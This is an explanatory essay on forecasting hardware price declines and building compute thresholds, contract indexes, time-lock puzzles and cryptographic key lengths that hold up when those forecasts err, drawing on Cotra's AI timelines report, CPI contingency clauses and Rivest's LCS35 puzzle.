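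No statistical test can settle whether a trend has changed soon after a suspected break, because a few slow years may just be a run of bad shocks. It is better to make one forecast from the whole record and another from the years since the suspected break, and to require any planning rule to work under both. If there is an engineering reason for the slowdown, as there was when chip makers could no longer lower transistor voltage, the second forecast deserves more weight.

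Physical limits make the errors lopsided. In a random walk with drift, the median price keeps falling forever, but a transistor cannot be smaller than the atoms it is made of. A planner can add a ceiling on total improvement, but the estimate of that ceiling is uncertain. Progress may also slow long before the ceiling, as each further step costs more. For horizons beyond a decade, it seems sensible to put more probability on slower progress than the symmetrical formula does. The slight bias in the long hindcasts also supports this.

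The choice of technologies makes the hindcasts look better than they should. Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies were improving by looking at each one's full record, including years after most of the forecast dates. The 13 they dropped include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13 percent a year on the logarithmic scale, and petrol, whose cost hardly changed. A forecaster at an early date could not have known to leave them out. Farmer and Lafond's database also includes only technologies whose costs someone had collected. Rules about hardware have the same problem, because people write a falling price into a rule after it has fallen steeply for a while, which may be when the easy gains are running out.

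### Wright's law

Time does not make chips cheaper by itself, so a forecaster might prefer a variable closer to the cause. Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft production, says that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. On a logarithmic scale:

change in y = ω × change in x + shock

Here x is the logarithm of the total number of units ever made, and ω is a negative number that measures how strongly cost responds to that total. If cost falls by 20 percent each time the total doubles, ω is −0.32.

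In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested this model against the time-based random walk on 51 products. The two tended to forecast about equally well because cumulative production of most products grows at a fairly steady exponential rate, r. The drift then equals ω × r, and both models make the same forecast with the same expected error.

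Wright's law and the time-based model give different forecasts when production growth changes. Suppose cumulative production has been doubling every year and cost falls 20 percent per doubling. If that growth continues, both models predict a ninefold fall in cost over the next ten years. If cumulative production starts to double only every three years, Wright's law predicts a twofold fall, while the time-based forecast stays at ninefold. Cumulative production naturally grows more slowly in a mature industry because, once yearly output levels off, each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

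In Wright's model, the part of the squared error that comes from a poorly estimated rate is:

t²/m × (future growth rate)² ÷ [(past growth rate)² + variance of past growth]

Both growth rates are averages for cumulative production. This error is smaller when past production grew unevenly, because the forecaster has seen how cost responds to both fast and slow growth. Production usually grows at a steady exponential rate, which makes it hard to tell whether cost depends on production or on time.

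The comparison also favours Wright's law because Lafond and colleagues gave the model the actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Lower prices may also increase production, as well as result from it. An earlier study by Alberth found Wright's law far more accurate than a time trend, while one by Nagy and others, with data and methods closer to those of Lafond and colleagues, found the two about equally accurate.

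For a rule that runs for a fixed number of years, the time-based forecast is simpler and loses little accuracy. Wright's law is more useful for estimating what would happen if demand changed. A planner who suspects that AI chip production cannot keep growing at its current rate should expect costs to fall more slowly than the recent trend implies, and can use Wright's law to estimate roughly how much more slowly.

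### Cotra's hardware forecast

Two well-known forecasts of AI progress rely on assumptions about hardware prices decades ahead, and enough time has passed to check the early years. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a report on when developers could afford the computation to train an AI system with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold improvement. At that rate, prices would level off after about 50 years.

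Cotra chose this rate as a compromise between the slower progress of 2008 to 2018 and the faster trend before it, which had lasted much longer and continued through several changes of technology. She also expected a one-time gain of about sixfold from chips specialised for AI. She called her hardware price estimates the ones "most likely to be knowably mistaken" because she had not interviewed any hardware experts. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* calls the assumed rate too optimistic for a 50-year forecast.

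Cotra's forecast rate has been fairly accurate so far. A halving in price every 2.5 years means that price-performance grows 32 percent a year. One of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips is 30 percent, and its later series weighted by spending gives 49 percent. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also judges that Cotra's growth rate for FLOP per dollar was close. Five years of accuracy is little evidence of whether the rate can last for 50.

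The starting value was much further off. In the 2020 model, Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, but in 2022 she revised this to 3.8 × 10^18. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes three reasons for the change. Cotra had based the price on a chip that was about to be replaced by a successor two to three times as good, large companies paid only a third to a half of the public rental price, and programs had begun to use about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. None of these is a change in the long-run trend, but together they amount to a factor of more than nine, or eight years of progress at Cotra's own rate.

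Other forecasters made a similar mistake. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier contests) gave a median forecast of 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar for 2024, and their forecasts implied a halving time of 4.1 years up to 2050. Their question was slightly different, about retail prices, which explains part of the gap. But one team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia table, so they predicted future prices worse than those already available. Anyone who writes a hardware forecast into a rule should check the starting value against a current price quote before debating the trend.

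The model also had no margin of error around the rate, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, criticised it for using a single halving time instead of a distribution. Farmer and Lafond's method can estimate the missing margin. The central forecast for 2025 to 2050 is a thousandfold gain. If Cotra had 30 yearly changes to work from, with the volatility typical of a technology improving at that rate, and θ is 0.63, the 95 percent band would run from 13-fold to 79,000-fold, equivalent to almost 16 years of progress either way.

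### The 38-fold forecast

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the chance that AI could soon do nearly all human work at human cost or less. They based their hardware forecast on two generations of Nvidia chips. Performance per dollar rose about 2.1-fold in the three years between the A100 and the H100, or about 27 percent a year, close to Epoch AI's older trend for GPUs. At that pace, fifteen years gives about a 38-fold improvement. They stopped at fifteen years to leave five more for building factories and producing the chips. Their final range was 10-fold to 100-fold.

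The range from 10-fold to 100-fold is narrower than it looks. Suppose the forecast was based on 15 yearly changes, about the length of Epoch AI's older GPU record, with volatility typical of a 27 percent rate. A random walk centred on 38-fold would then land in that range about two-thirds of the time if the shocks were independent, and a little over half the time if they were correlated, with θ at 0.63. With correlated shocks, the 95 percent band runs from 1.5-fold to almost 1,000-fold.

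Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divide the H100's gain in speed into a 50 percent increase in transistor density, a 40 percent increase in clock speed and a 50 percent increase in the work each transistor does per clock step. They expected all three gains to slow, and were especially confident about clock speed, yet their central figure assumes a 2.1-fold gain in performance per dollar each generation, or 38-fold over five generations. Without the clock's contribution, the gain would be 1.5-fold per generation and about 8-fold over five, which is below their range.

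But removing one component from the trend can mislead, as the previous generation shows. Between the V100 and the A100, clock speed fell by 10 percent, yet performance per dollar rose about fourfold because of improvements elsewhere. The best argument for extrapolating the total is that its trend can continue while its sources change. Those changes also make a forecast based on one pair of chips fragile, since the V100 and A100 alone would have given a rate of about 60 percent a year.

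So far the rate of 27 percent a year has been somewhat too low. Epoch AI's spending-weighted average rose 2.5-fold from early 2023 to late 2025, compared with 1.9-fold at that rate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also argued that chip makers never unexpectedly beat their plans, and cited TSMC's forecast that its 2 nm process would be "more than 10 percent" denser than its predecessor. TSMC now gives 15 percent for a whole chip. Both differences are small. The gap between 2.5-fold and 1.9-fold only slightly exceeds one year's typical shock, so it gives almost no information about whether the gain by 2038 will be nearer 10-fold or 100-fold.

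## Choosing between a fixed number, a preset schedule and a measured index

A 20-year hardware forecast can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so anyone writing a long-lived rule has to plan for that error. Suppose a research council wants a panel to approve every project that uses more than $1 million of computing, adjusted for inflation. It sets the limit as an amount of computation, because a university with donated or discounted machines could avoid a limit set in dollars. The limit is 10^24 FLOP, which is what $1 million buys when the rule takes effect. As computing gets cheaper, the limit has to rise to keep matching $1 million of computing in inflation-adjusted terms.

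The council could set a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP, which would stand until someone amended it. A preset schedule could double the limit every two years, the doubling time the council forecasts. A measured index would tie the limit to a published price series. A self-correcting rule could set the limit each year at the level that 5 percent of the previous year's projects exceeded. Like Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment, the best-known rule of this kind, it would need no hardware forecast. A review clause could require a committee to reset the limit every five years, as officials have periodically reviewed export controls on computers.

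| Form | What the author must know in advance | How it fails | Who can manipulate it | What people can predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | That prices will hardly change, or that someone will amend the rule | Its dollar value changes with every change in price | Lobbyists at drafting; later, anyone who can block an amendment | The number, but not its dollar value |
| Preset schedule | The doubling time over the whole period | An error in the rate compounds | Lobbyists at drafting | Every future number, but not its dollar value |
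| Measured index | Which series fits the purpose, and what replaces it | The series ends, changes method or is biased | Sellers who supply the prices; the publisher | Roughly the dollar value, but not the number |
| Self-correcting rule | Which outcome to hold steady | The outcome changes for reasons other than hardware | People whose behaviour the rule responds to | Roughly the outcome, but not the number |
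| Review clause | Who will review, when, and by what test | Reviews come late or not at all | Lobbyists at every review | Little beyond the next review |

Under a preset schedule, a university knows exactly how many FLOP it may use in year 15, but not whether that will cost $1 million or $6 million. A measured index makes the cost predictable but not the number of FLOP. Someone designing a machine may care more about knowing the number, and someone planning a budget about knowing the cost.

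### How fast a preset schedule drifts

Let a be the doubling time that the schedule assumes and b the actual one. After T years the schedule has multiplied the limit by 2^(T/a), whereas the right limit has grown by 2^(T/b). Dividing the first by the second gives the error:

error factor = 2^(T/a − T/b)

A result above 1 means that the limit is too high. If the council assumes a doubling time of two years and the actual time is 2.5, the schedule doubles the limit ten times over 20 years instead of eight, so the limit ends up four times too high. If it assumes 18 months and the actual time is three years, the schedule produces 13.3 doublings over the same period instead of 6.7, and the limit ends up about 100 times too high.

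The formula can also be turned round to show how long a schedule stays within a tolerable error. If the assumed doubling time is too short, the limit becomes k times too high after:

T = log₂(k) × a × b ÷ (b − a)

The limit is double what it should be after ten years in the first case and after three in the second. If the assumed doubling time is two years and the actual one is three, the limit reaches double the correct value after six years.

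A fixed number is a schedule that assumes no growth, and its error factor is 2^(−T/b), where T is the time elapsed and b is the actual doubling time. A schedule does better than a fixed number unless it assumes more than twice the actual number of doublings. If the schedule assumes a doubling every 18 months and the actual doubling time is three years, the two are equally bad. After 20 years, the schedule is about 100 times too high and the fixed number about 100 times too low. If prices stop falling, as memory prices did for years after 2011, the fixed number is the better rule.

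### Errors in the starting value

If the first limit is wrong by a factor s, the total error after T years is s × 2^(T/a − T/b). The factor s is constant, but the second factor grows every year. A large starting error can still matter more for decades. Confusing a doubling time of two years with one of 2.5 years would take about 32 years to produce an error as large as the ninefold one in Cotra's starting value.

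An error in the rate takes years to show up. The council can distinguish it from an error in the starting value by plotting the ratio of the scheduled limit to the correct limit on a logarithmic scale. A constant distance from 1 suggests that the starting value is wrong, while a growing distance suggests that the rate is wrong.

The two errors can also temporarily cancel out. If the limit starts at half its proper value and doubles every two years instead of every 2.5, it will be exactly right in year ten, and a check that year would not reveal either error. By year 20, the limit will be twice its proper value.

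### One limit over 20 years

The table shows how many dollars' worth of computing a project could use in year 20 without approval. The target is $1 million. One column gives the amount if the council's forecast was right, and the other gives the amount if the actual doubling time was three years.

| Form of the limit | Doubling time 2 years, as forecast | Doubling time 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | $1,000 | $9,800 |
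| Schedule, doubling every 2 years | $1,000,000 | $10,100,000 |
| Index that misses one doubling in ten | $500,000 | $630,000 |
| Self-correcting, from last year's projects | $707,000 | $794,000 |
| Reset every 5 years, just before the fourth review | $177,000 | $315,000 |
| Schedule, also reset every 5 years | $1,000,000 | $1,800,000 |

A measured index drifts too, because a bias in the measured rate compounds as a wrong forecast does. Assuming that the index misses one doubling in ten is mild, given how widely estimates of Intel's price declines differed.

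The self-correcting rule does well here because its only error is a one-year lag, but this assumes that project budgets stay the same. If budgets doubled every decade in real terms and the doubling time were three years, the limit would be worth about $3 million in year 20. The panel would still see 5 percent of projects, but many projects above $1 million would no longer need its approval. Departments could also pad their projects with useless computation to raise next year's limit.

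The review clause depends on the committee carrying out its reviews. If it skipped the year-15 review, the limit would be worth only $99,000 just before the next one, again assuming a three-year doubling time. Adding reviews to the schedule works better because the committee then has to correct only the forecast error, rather than the whole change in prices since the last review. This combination looks like the best choice for this limit if the council has no reliable index.

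### When a noisy index is worse than a forecast

An index can also make a rule worse by adding noise. Suppose the right limit varies around its forecast by v percent and the index varies around its own forecast by w percent, with a correlation of r between the two. These are standard deviations. The expected squared error of a schedule set at the forecast is v². If the limit instead moves in proportion to the index, the expected squared error is:

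v² + w² − 2rvw

This is smaller than v² if w/(rv) is less than 2. The economists Newell and Pizer derived approximately this condition when they compared fixed caps on carbon emissions with caps linked to national income. They found that neither kind of cap was better for every country.

If v is 50 percent, w is 60 percent and r is 0.8, the index reduces the typical error from 50 to 36 percent. If r is only 0.5, the typical error rises to 56 percent and the council should keep the schedule. The index usually compares better over a longer period, because forecast errors accumulate while random errors in a price survey mostly do not. A steady bias in the survey does accumulate, so the council should worry about it more than about random errors.

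### When one kind of error costs more

The council may consider it worse to let expensive projects through than to send cheap ones to the panel. If the cost of an error is proportional to the number of doublings by which the limit misses, the council should choose a limit that the right one has probability p of falling below:

p = cost of a doubling too low ÷ (cost of a doubling too low + cost of a doubling too high)

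If a limit that is too high costs four times as much as one that is too low, p is one-fifth. The median forecast for year ten is a 32-fold increase, but if the forecast spread is the same as for the weather office's bill, the council should choose an increase of only about eightfold. This means doubling about every 3.3 years instead of every two.

As long as computing keeps getting cheaper, a fixed upper limit becomes stricter every year, while a fixed minimum requirement, such as the least computation that an attacker should need, becomes weaker. The added strictness may be acceptable if it does little harm, but a drafter who is happy with a fixed maximum may still need a schedule or reviews for a minimum.

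### Caps, floors, stop dates and triggers

A cap limits how far an adjustment can go up, and a floor limits how far it can go down. In *How to Use the Consumer Price Index for Escalation*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics suggests that parties to an indexed contract consider both. Crawford and Stewart (2012), in *Writing an escalation contract using the Consumer Price Index*, give a 10 percent ceiling on each year's increase as an example. They also advise parties to decide in advance whether a payment should fall when the index does.

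These suggestions were made for consumer prices, which usually rise. Some contracts use the starting price as a floor, so payments can only go up. In a hardware contract, such a floor would prevent the buyer from benefiting from cheaper computing.

A cap can distort later payments if the drafters apply it to the wrong calculation. Suppose a memory contract caps each year's increase at 20 percent, and the index doubles in one year and halves in the next. If the parties adjust the previous year's payment, a payment of $100 rises to $120 and then falls to $60, even though prices are back where they started. If they instead calculate each payment from the starting price and then apply the cap, the payment rises to $120 and returns to $100.

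A stop date ends a schedule before its error becomes too large. If the council thinks the doubling time could be anywhere from two to three years and can accept a limit up to twice as high as it should be, a two-year schedule should stop after six years. The rule must also specify what happens after that date, because if the limit stays where it is, the council has a fixed number again.

A trigger starts a review when a measurement leaves a stated range. The council could require a review whenever the scheduled limit costs less than $500,000 or more than $2 million at current prices. With a three-year doubling time, the cost would leave this range in year six, and if the forecast were right it would never do so. A trigger can work with rougher data than an index can. An estimate 30 percent too high would start that review about two years early, whereas under an index the same error would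 change the limit directly. To avoid reacting to a brief shortage, the council could require prices to stay outside the range for a full year.

### Rules against discretion

Reviews can correct forecasting errors, but letting the committee change the limit whenever it likes can produce bad results even when officials are competent and well-meaning. Kydland and Prescott (1977) explain why in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. Suppose a government does not want houses on a flood plain and says it will not build dams there. Once people have built houses anyway, protecting them becomes the best available policy. People can foresee this, so they build, and the government ends up with both the houses and the cost of the dams.

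The problem is that an official who chooses the best policy today takes earlier private decisions as given, although those decisions depended on what people expected the official to do. In Kydland and Prescott's two-period model, choosing policy this way is optimal only if later policy has no effect on earlier decisions, or if changes in those decisions would not affect social welfare.

A computing limit can have the same problem. A university might build a shared machine for projects just below the limit. Once the machine exists, the committee can lower the limit and examine more projects, and the machine will still be there. If the university expects that, it may build a smaller machine or none, even if the council wanted the larger one.

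Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that people can easily see when officials depart from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggest, for example, a two-year delay before new rules take effect. But if computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a hardware limit based on today's prices would be half what it should be by the time it applied. The committee would have to forecast prices two years ahead, which is still much easier than forecasting them 20 years ahead.

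Kydland and Prescott allow a policy to depend on things that everyone can observe, so an index formula or a trigger counts as a rule just as a fixed number does. A policy loses credibility when its makers are free to choose a new limit after other people have committed their money.

Reviews can also be credible under some conditions. In *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (2003), Stokey explains that the problem arises only when private decisions depend on expected policy and also affect other people. If most projects rent machines by the hour, few people commit money years ahead, and the council loses little by deciding at each review. She also describes Barro and Gordon's result that concern for reputation can keep officials to their promises if they face the same choice repeatedly and people are patient enough. Reputation works best when people can easily see what officials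 have done. A committee that meets every five years has few chances to build a reputation, so it should at least publish its price data and its calculation.

Stokey also favors rules that are hard to change because some officials are short-sighted, misguided or greedy. This seems at least as relevant to hardware limits, since firms with money at stake will lobby at every review.

A compromise is to let officials choose within bounds. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2003) models a central bank that has private information about the economy but is tempted to create surprise inflation. The best arrangement in the model is a legal cap on inflation, with the bank free to choose any rate below it. The cap is tighter when the temptation is stronger, and if the temptation is strong enough, the bank has no discretion at all. This is a theoretical result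 about central banking, so it supports bounded reviews of computing limits only by analogy.

How large the bound needs to be depends on the underlying rule. Suppose the doubling time is three years and the committee may change the limit by at most a factor of two at each five-yearly review. A fixed number would need to rise 3.2-fold at each review, which exceeds the bound. A schedule that doubles the limit every two years would need a correction of only 1.8-fold, which the bound allows.

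### Writing a contract around a price index

There is more practical guidance for measured indexes than for fixed numbers or preset schedules, because many contracts already use them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index (PPI) Guide for Price Adjustment* estimates that its producer price indexes help adjust agreements worth trillions of dollars over their lifetimes. Much of its advice is about wording. No single series is called "the Producer Price Index", so a contract should give the exact title and code. The contract should also name a month rather than a day, because the index "as of September 30" could mean the figure for August, September or October.

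The Bureau revises producer prices for up to four months after it first publishes them, so the contract should specify which version applies. It should name the starting month rather than copy that month's index value, which will change if the Bureau resets the scale. Payments should change by the same percentage as the index, not by the number of index points. In the guide's example, a rise from 178.4 to 187.7 is 9.3 points but 5.2 percent.

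The Bureau of Labor Statistics recommends tying a contract price to an index of the seller's costs instead of an index of the product itself. If most sellers used the index for their own product, none could raise prices until the index rose, and the index could not rise until they raised prices. This risk is greater when one company dominates a market, as Intel did in desktop processors. But the advice is awkward for hardware buyers, because an index of a chip maker's wages, energy and materials would miss most of the gains from better chips. For a large contract with a dominant supplier, it may be safer to use prices from competing sellers or an annual test purchase.

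### When the series is missing or ends

Detailed indexes fit a product better but are more likely to have gaps or disappear. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cites an index for custom metal tanks that was unavailable from July 2011 to September 2012. It advises contract writers to name a successor index and suggests the next broader index as a default. It does not write contract wording or settle disputes.

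A broader index can keep a hardware contract running but change what it pays. Suppose a processor index was falling by 20 percent a year when it ended, and the broader electronics index falls by 3 percent a year. After five years on the new index, the buyer would pay 2.6 times as much as if the old trend had continued. The parties should therefore compare the two rates before they sign. They also need to join the series correctly:

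payment = starting payment × (old index at the switch ÷ old index at the start) × (new index now ÷ new index at the switch)

The US Treasury has a more complete fallback clause for its inflation-protected bonds, whose payments follow the consumer price index (CPI). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pt. 356, App. B* (2014), the Treasury ignores later revisions to a published figure. It replaces the index if the Bureau discontinues it, or if the Treasury Secretary judges that a fundamental change in the index has materially harmed investors. The Treasury must consult the Bureau about the replacement, but the Secretary's decision is final. If a month's figure is not out by the end of the following month, the Treasury extends the trend of the last 12 months:

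missing CPI = last CPI × (last CPI ÷ CPI 12 months earlier)^(1/12)

The Treasury needed this clause in late 2025, when a government shutdown stopped the Bureau from collecting October prices. The Bureau never published an overall CPI for that month. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities* announced a substitute of 325.604 that would stand even if the Bureau later produced an actual figure. The substitute was higher than both the September index, 324.800, and the November index, which TreasuryDirect's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)* (2025) gives as 324.122.

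That does not prove the formula overestimated October prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains that the bureau carried old prices forward into its October calculations, which can make inflation look too low when prices are rising. The November figure built on those calculations.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, another federal agency, filled the same gap with the average of the September and November values, WKZO reported. For the overall index, that gives about 324.46, or 0.35 percent less than the Treasury's figure, a difference of $3.5 million on a $1 billion payment. Mondo Visione reported that ISDA, the trade association for derivatives markets, recommended the Treasury's method for new inflation swaps because inconsistent substitutes threatened to disrupt trading. A contract writer can avoid this disagreement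 by choosing a substitute formula in advance, even an imperfect one.

The Treasury's formula for replacing missing index figures suits an index that changes by a few percent a year. If a memory index had risen fivefold in 12 months, the formula would add 14 percent for each missing month, and after six months the substitute would be 2.2 times the last published figure. A hardware contract should cap this extrapolation or switch to another series after a month or two.

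An index can also become less reliable while still being published on time. When the Bureau cannot collect a price, it estimates one, preferably from similar items in the same area. Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025) reported that the share of these estimates relying on a less suitable comparison rose from 9 percent in February 2025 to 36 percent in August. A clause that applies only when a figure is missing would not cover this. The parties could add a trigger based on the share of estimated prices, or on the gap between the index and a few actual price quotes.

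## Setting cryptographic lifetimes: time-lock puzzles and key lengths

Someone who encrypts a message chooses how much computation an attacker will need to read it, and cannot raise that amount once the message is public. In April 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle called LCS35, which he designed to take 35 years to solve, along with the hardware forecast he used to set its difficulty. MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science had filled a time capsule for its 35th anniversary and promised to open it when somebody solved the puzzle.

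### How the puzzle works

Most code-breaking can be shared among many computers, so a task that takes one machine 35 years would take 35 machines one year. Rivest needed a task whose steps must be done in order. The solver starts with 2, squares it, divides by a published number n, and keeps the remainder, then does the same with each new remainder. The remainder after t rounds unlocks the message. Each round depends on the previous result, so extra machines don't help.

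Rivest built a shortcut into the puzzle so that he could compute the answer without waiting 35 years. The number n is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Anyone who knows them can divide 2^t by (p − 1)(q − 1), keep the remainder, and raise 2 to this much smaller power.

For n = 33 = 3 × 11 and t = 5, starting from 2 and squaring five times modulo 33 gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and finally 4. Someone who knows the factors can use a shortcut. Dividing 2^5 = 32 by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 leaves 12, and dividing 2^12 = 4,096 by 33 leaves 4, the same answer. Rivest's n was about 2,048 bits long, far too large for anyone to factor.

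### Rivest's schedule

To choose t, Rivest added up the squarings a solver could do in each of 35 years if the solver switched to a faster computer every year. The code in Rivest (1999), *Program to create "Time-Lock Puzzle" for LCS35 Time Capsule*, starts at 3,000 squarings a second. The speed then grows by 22.04 percent a year through 2012 and 7.5 percent a year afterwards, rates Rivest took from the chip industry's roadmaps. The total is 79,685,186,856,218 squarings, or about 80 trillion.

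| Year | Scheduled squarings per second | Share of the puzzle done by year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 2005 | 9,900 | 1.6% |
| 2012 | 40,000 | 8% |
| 2019 | 75,000 | 25% |
| 2026 | 125,000 | 53% |
| 2033 | 207,000 | 100% |

Nearly half of the puzzle's work falls in the last seven years. Someone who began in 2016 would have missed only 14 percent of it and finished less than two years late. The early years therefore gave almost no protection, and the puzzle's lifetime depended on how fast computers would be near the end.

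### Two solutions in 2019

Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the puzzle on April 15, 2019, using an ordinary desktop processor. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, gives Fabrot's computing time as three years and three months. A group called Cryptophage finished on May 10 after two months, using an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure for a particular job. Dividing 80 trillion by each duration gives the solver's average speed.

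| | Squarings per second | Multiple of the 1999 speed | Multiple of the scheduled speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule, 2016 to early 2019 | 66,000 | 22 | 1 |
| Fabrot | 780,000 | 260 | 12 |
| Cryptophage | 15 million | 5,000 | 200 |

Faster chips explain only a small part of the gap. Combining Flamm's growth rates for single-task speed gives roughly a 30-fold gain between 1999 and 2015, when Intel launched Fabrot's processor, whereas Rivest had planned for a 19-fold gain. His hardware forecast was therefore too low by a factor of about 1.6, which is good by the standards of such forecasts. Its accuracy was partly luck, because growth was faster than he expected at first and then slowed when clock speeds stalled, years before 2013.

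That leaves a factor of about nine for Fabrot, most of which probably came from software. In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest recalled estimating the starting speed with a program in Java, a general-purpose language, while Fabrot used a library written for arithmetic on very long numbers. Some of the factor may be hardware progress that general benchmarks miss, because a processor that multiplies 64-bit numbers needs only a quarter as many multiplications per squaring as one limited to 32 bits.

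The starting value was reasonable for ordinary software. Timings in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, by Lenstra and Verheul, imply that a popular 1999 PC running unoptimised code could do about 2,600 such multiplications a second. But a solver has good reason to optimise, so the schedule should have started from the speed of the fastest code anyone could write.

Cryptophage gained another factor of 20 by using parallel hardware within each squaring. Splitting a 2,048-bit number into 32 pieces of 64 bits turns one squaring into as many as 1,024 small multiplications, and a suitable chip can do many of them at once. The group also had a new squaring algorithm by Erdinç Öztürk of Sabanci University. In MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, Rivest said that nobody had avoided the 80 trillion squarings, but that each one needed far fewer resources than predicted.

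Rivest could have added a larger safety margin with almost no extra work, because his shortcut takes about as long for 200 times as many squarings. But a puzzle that took a specialised chip until 2034 would be hopeless to attempt on a desktop computer, so no choice of t, the number of squarings, gives both solvers the same finishing date.

### The successor puzzle

Rivest published a replacement, CSAIL2019, in May 2019. According to ScienceBlogs' *ron rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019), it requires 2^56 squarings, about 900 times as many as LCS35, and uses a 3,072-bit n. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* estimates that solving the puzzle will take at least 15 years, until 2034 or later. MIT has not announced a solution.

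The new puzzle looks more likely to be solved late than early. At Cryptophage's 2019 speed, it would take about 150 years. A solver who started at that speed and became 17 percent faster each year, the rate for single-task speed since 2005, would need 21 years, or 35 years at 7.5 percent. Finishing in 15 years would require growth of 29 percent a year. These estimates ignore the extra work of squaring longer numbers. A chip designed only for this puzzle could change them a great deal, as the FPGA did last time.

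Two rules limit the harm from a bad forecast. Like the LCS35 capsule, the new one has a fallback date. If nobody has solved the puzzle by September 2033, the laboratory's director will open the capsule in 2034. Rivest also lets solvers submit answers to shorter "milestone" versions of the puzzle, from 2^28 squarings upwards, which LCS35 did not allow. These answers give the laboratory a public measure of the solvers' speed.

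Anyone who factors n can use Rivest's shortcut and skip the squarings, so CSAIL2019 is no safer than a 3,072-bit key for RSA encryption.

### How Lenstra and Verheul chose key lengths

An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes, and whoever finds the primes can read the messages. In a symmetric system, sender and receiver share one secret key. If the system is well designed, an attacker can do no better than try every possible key, so each extra bit doubles the work. RSA keys have to be much longer because factoring methods are far faster than trying every possible factor.

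In 2001 Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul published a method for choosing both kinds of key for any year up to 2050. They began with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a symmetric system with 56-bit keys, and assumed that it gave businesses adequate protection in 1982. They then made three assumptions about attackers:

- The computing power and memory that a dollar buys double every 18 months.
- Attackers' budgets double every ten years, like the US economy measured in current dollars.
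- Better factoring methods halve the work of breaking a given RSA key every 18 months, while well-designed symmetric systems see no such progress.

A symmetric key needs one more bit for each doubling of the attacker's computing power, so for year y:

key length = 56 + (y − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10)

For 2026 this gives 56 + 44 × 0.767, or 90 bits. The computing effort available to an attacker has grown by a factor of about 14 billion since 1982.

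For RSA, the work of factoring a number n with the best published method, the number field sieve, grows roughly in proportion to:

L(n) = e^(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

Lenstra and Verheul scaled this formula to a 512-bit number that researchers had factored in 1999, at a cost of about a fiftieth of the work of breaking DES. The key length k must then satisfy:

L(2^k) ÷ L(2^512) ≥ 50 × 2^((y − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10)) × 2^((y − 1999) × 12/18)

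The last factor allows for better factoring methods after 1999. The result for 2026 is 2,236 bits. Lenstra and Verheul also give a lower figure of 1,792 bits, at which attacking RSA would cost as many dollars as attacking the symmetric key. It is lower because they expected factoring to need ordinary computers with plenty of memory, which cost more per calculation than chips that only test keys.

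Machines for breaking DES can be used to test the assumption that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months. Extrapolating from a 1980 design gives a $1 million machine in 1993 that finds a key in six hours. A 1993 design needed 3.5 hours. But a $130,000 machine built in 1998 was about 24 times slower than the assumption implied, which one expert attributed to the small scale of the project.

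Price-performance has since grown more slowly than assumed, but this has little effect on the key lengths needed. If it had doubled every 2.5 years from 2001, the 18-month assumption would have overstated the computing power attackers could buy in 2026 by a factor of 100. Correcting for that would shorten the symmetric key from 90 bits to 83 and the RSA key from 2,236 bits to about 1,960. The changes are small because a small increase in key length multiplies the attacker's work many times over. The error was also on the safe side, since it made keys longer than necessary.

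### The factoring record and official key lengths

The table compares the public factoring record with the last year for which Lenstra and Verheul considered keys of that length adequate.

| Length factored | Year factored | Last year considered adequate | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1999 | 1986 | 13 |
| 829 bits | 2020 | 1996 | 24 |
| 862 bits | September 2026 | 1997 | 29 |
| 896 bits | September 2026 | 1998 | 28 |

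By the L(n) formula, factoring 896 bits takes about 250,000 times as much work as factoring 512 bits. That increase equals 18 doublings in 27 years, or one every 18 months, from hardware, money and better methods combined. Lenstra and Verheul had allowed for 39 doublings over the same period.

They would not have accepted this as proof that their keys were too long. "Does anyone seriously believe that published attacks represent the state of the art?" they asked. After Michael Wiener presented the 1993 design for breaking DES, somebody offered him a similar machine, already five years old, for 85 percent of the price. Lenstra's later chapter, *Key Lengths*, cited a 2004 estimate that a special-purpose machine costing at most $1 million could factor a 1,024-bit number within a year. More than two decades later the public record is still below 1,024 bits, but that doesn't mean nobody has built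 such a machine.

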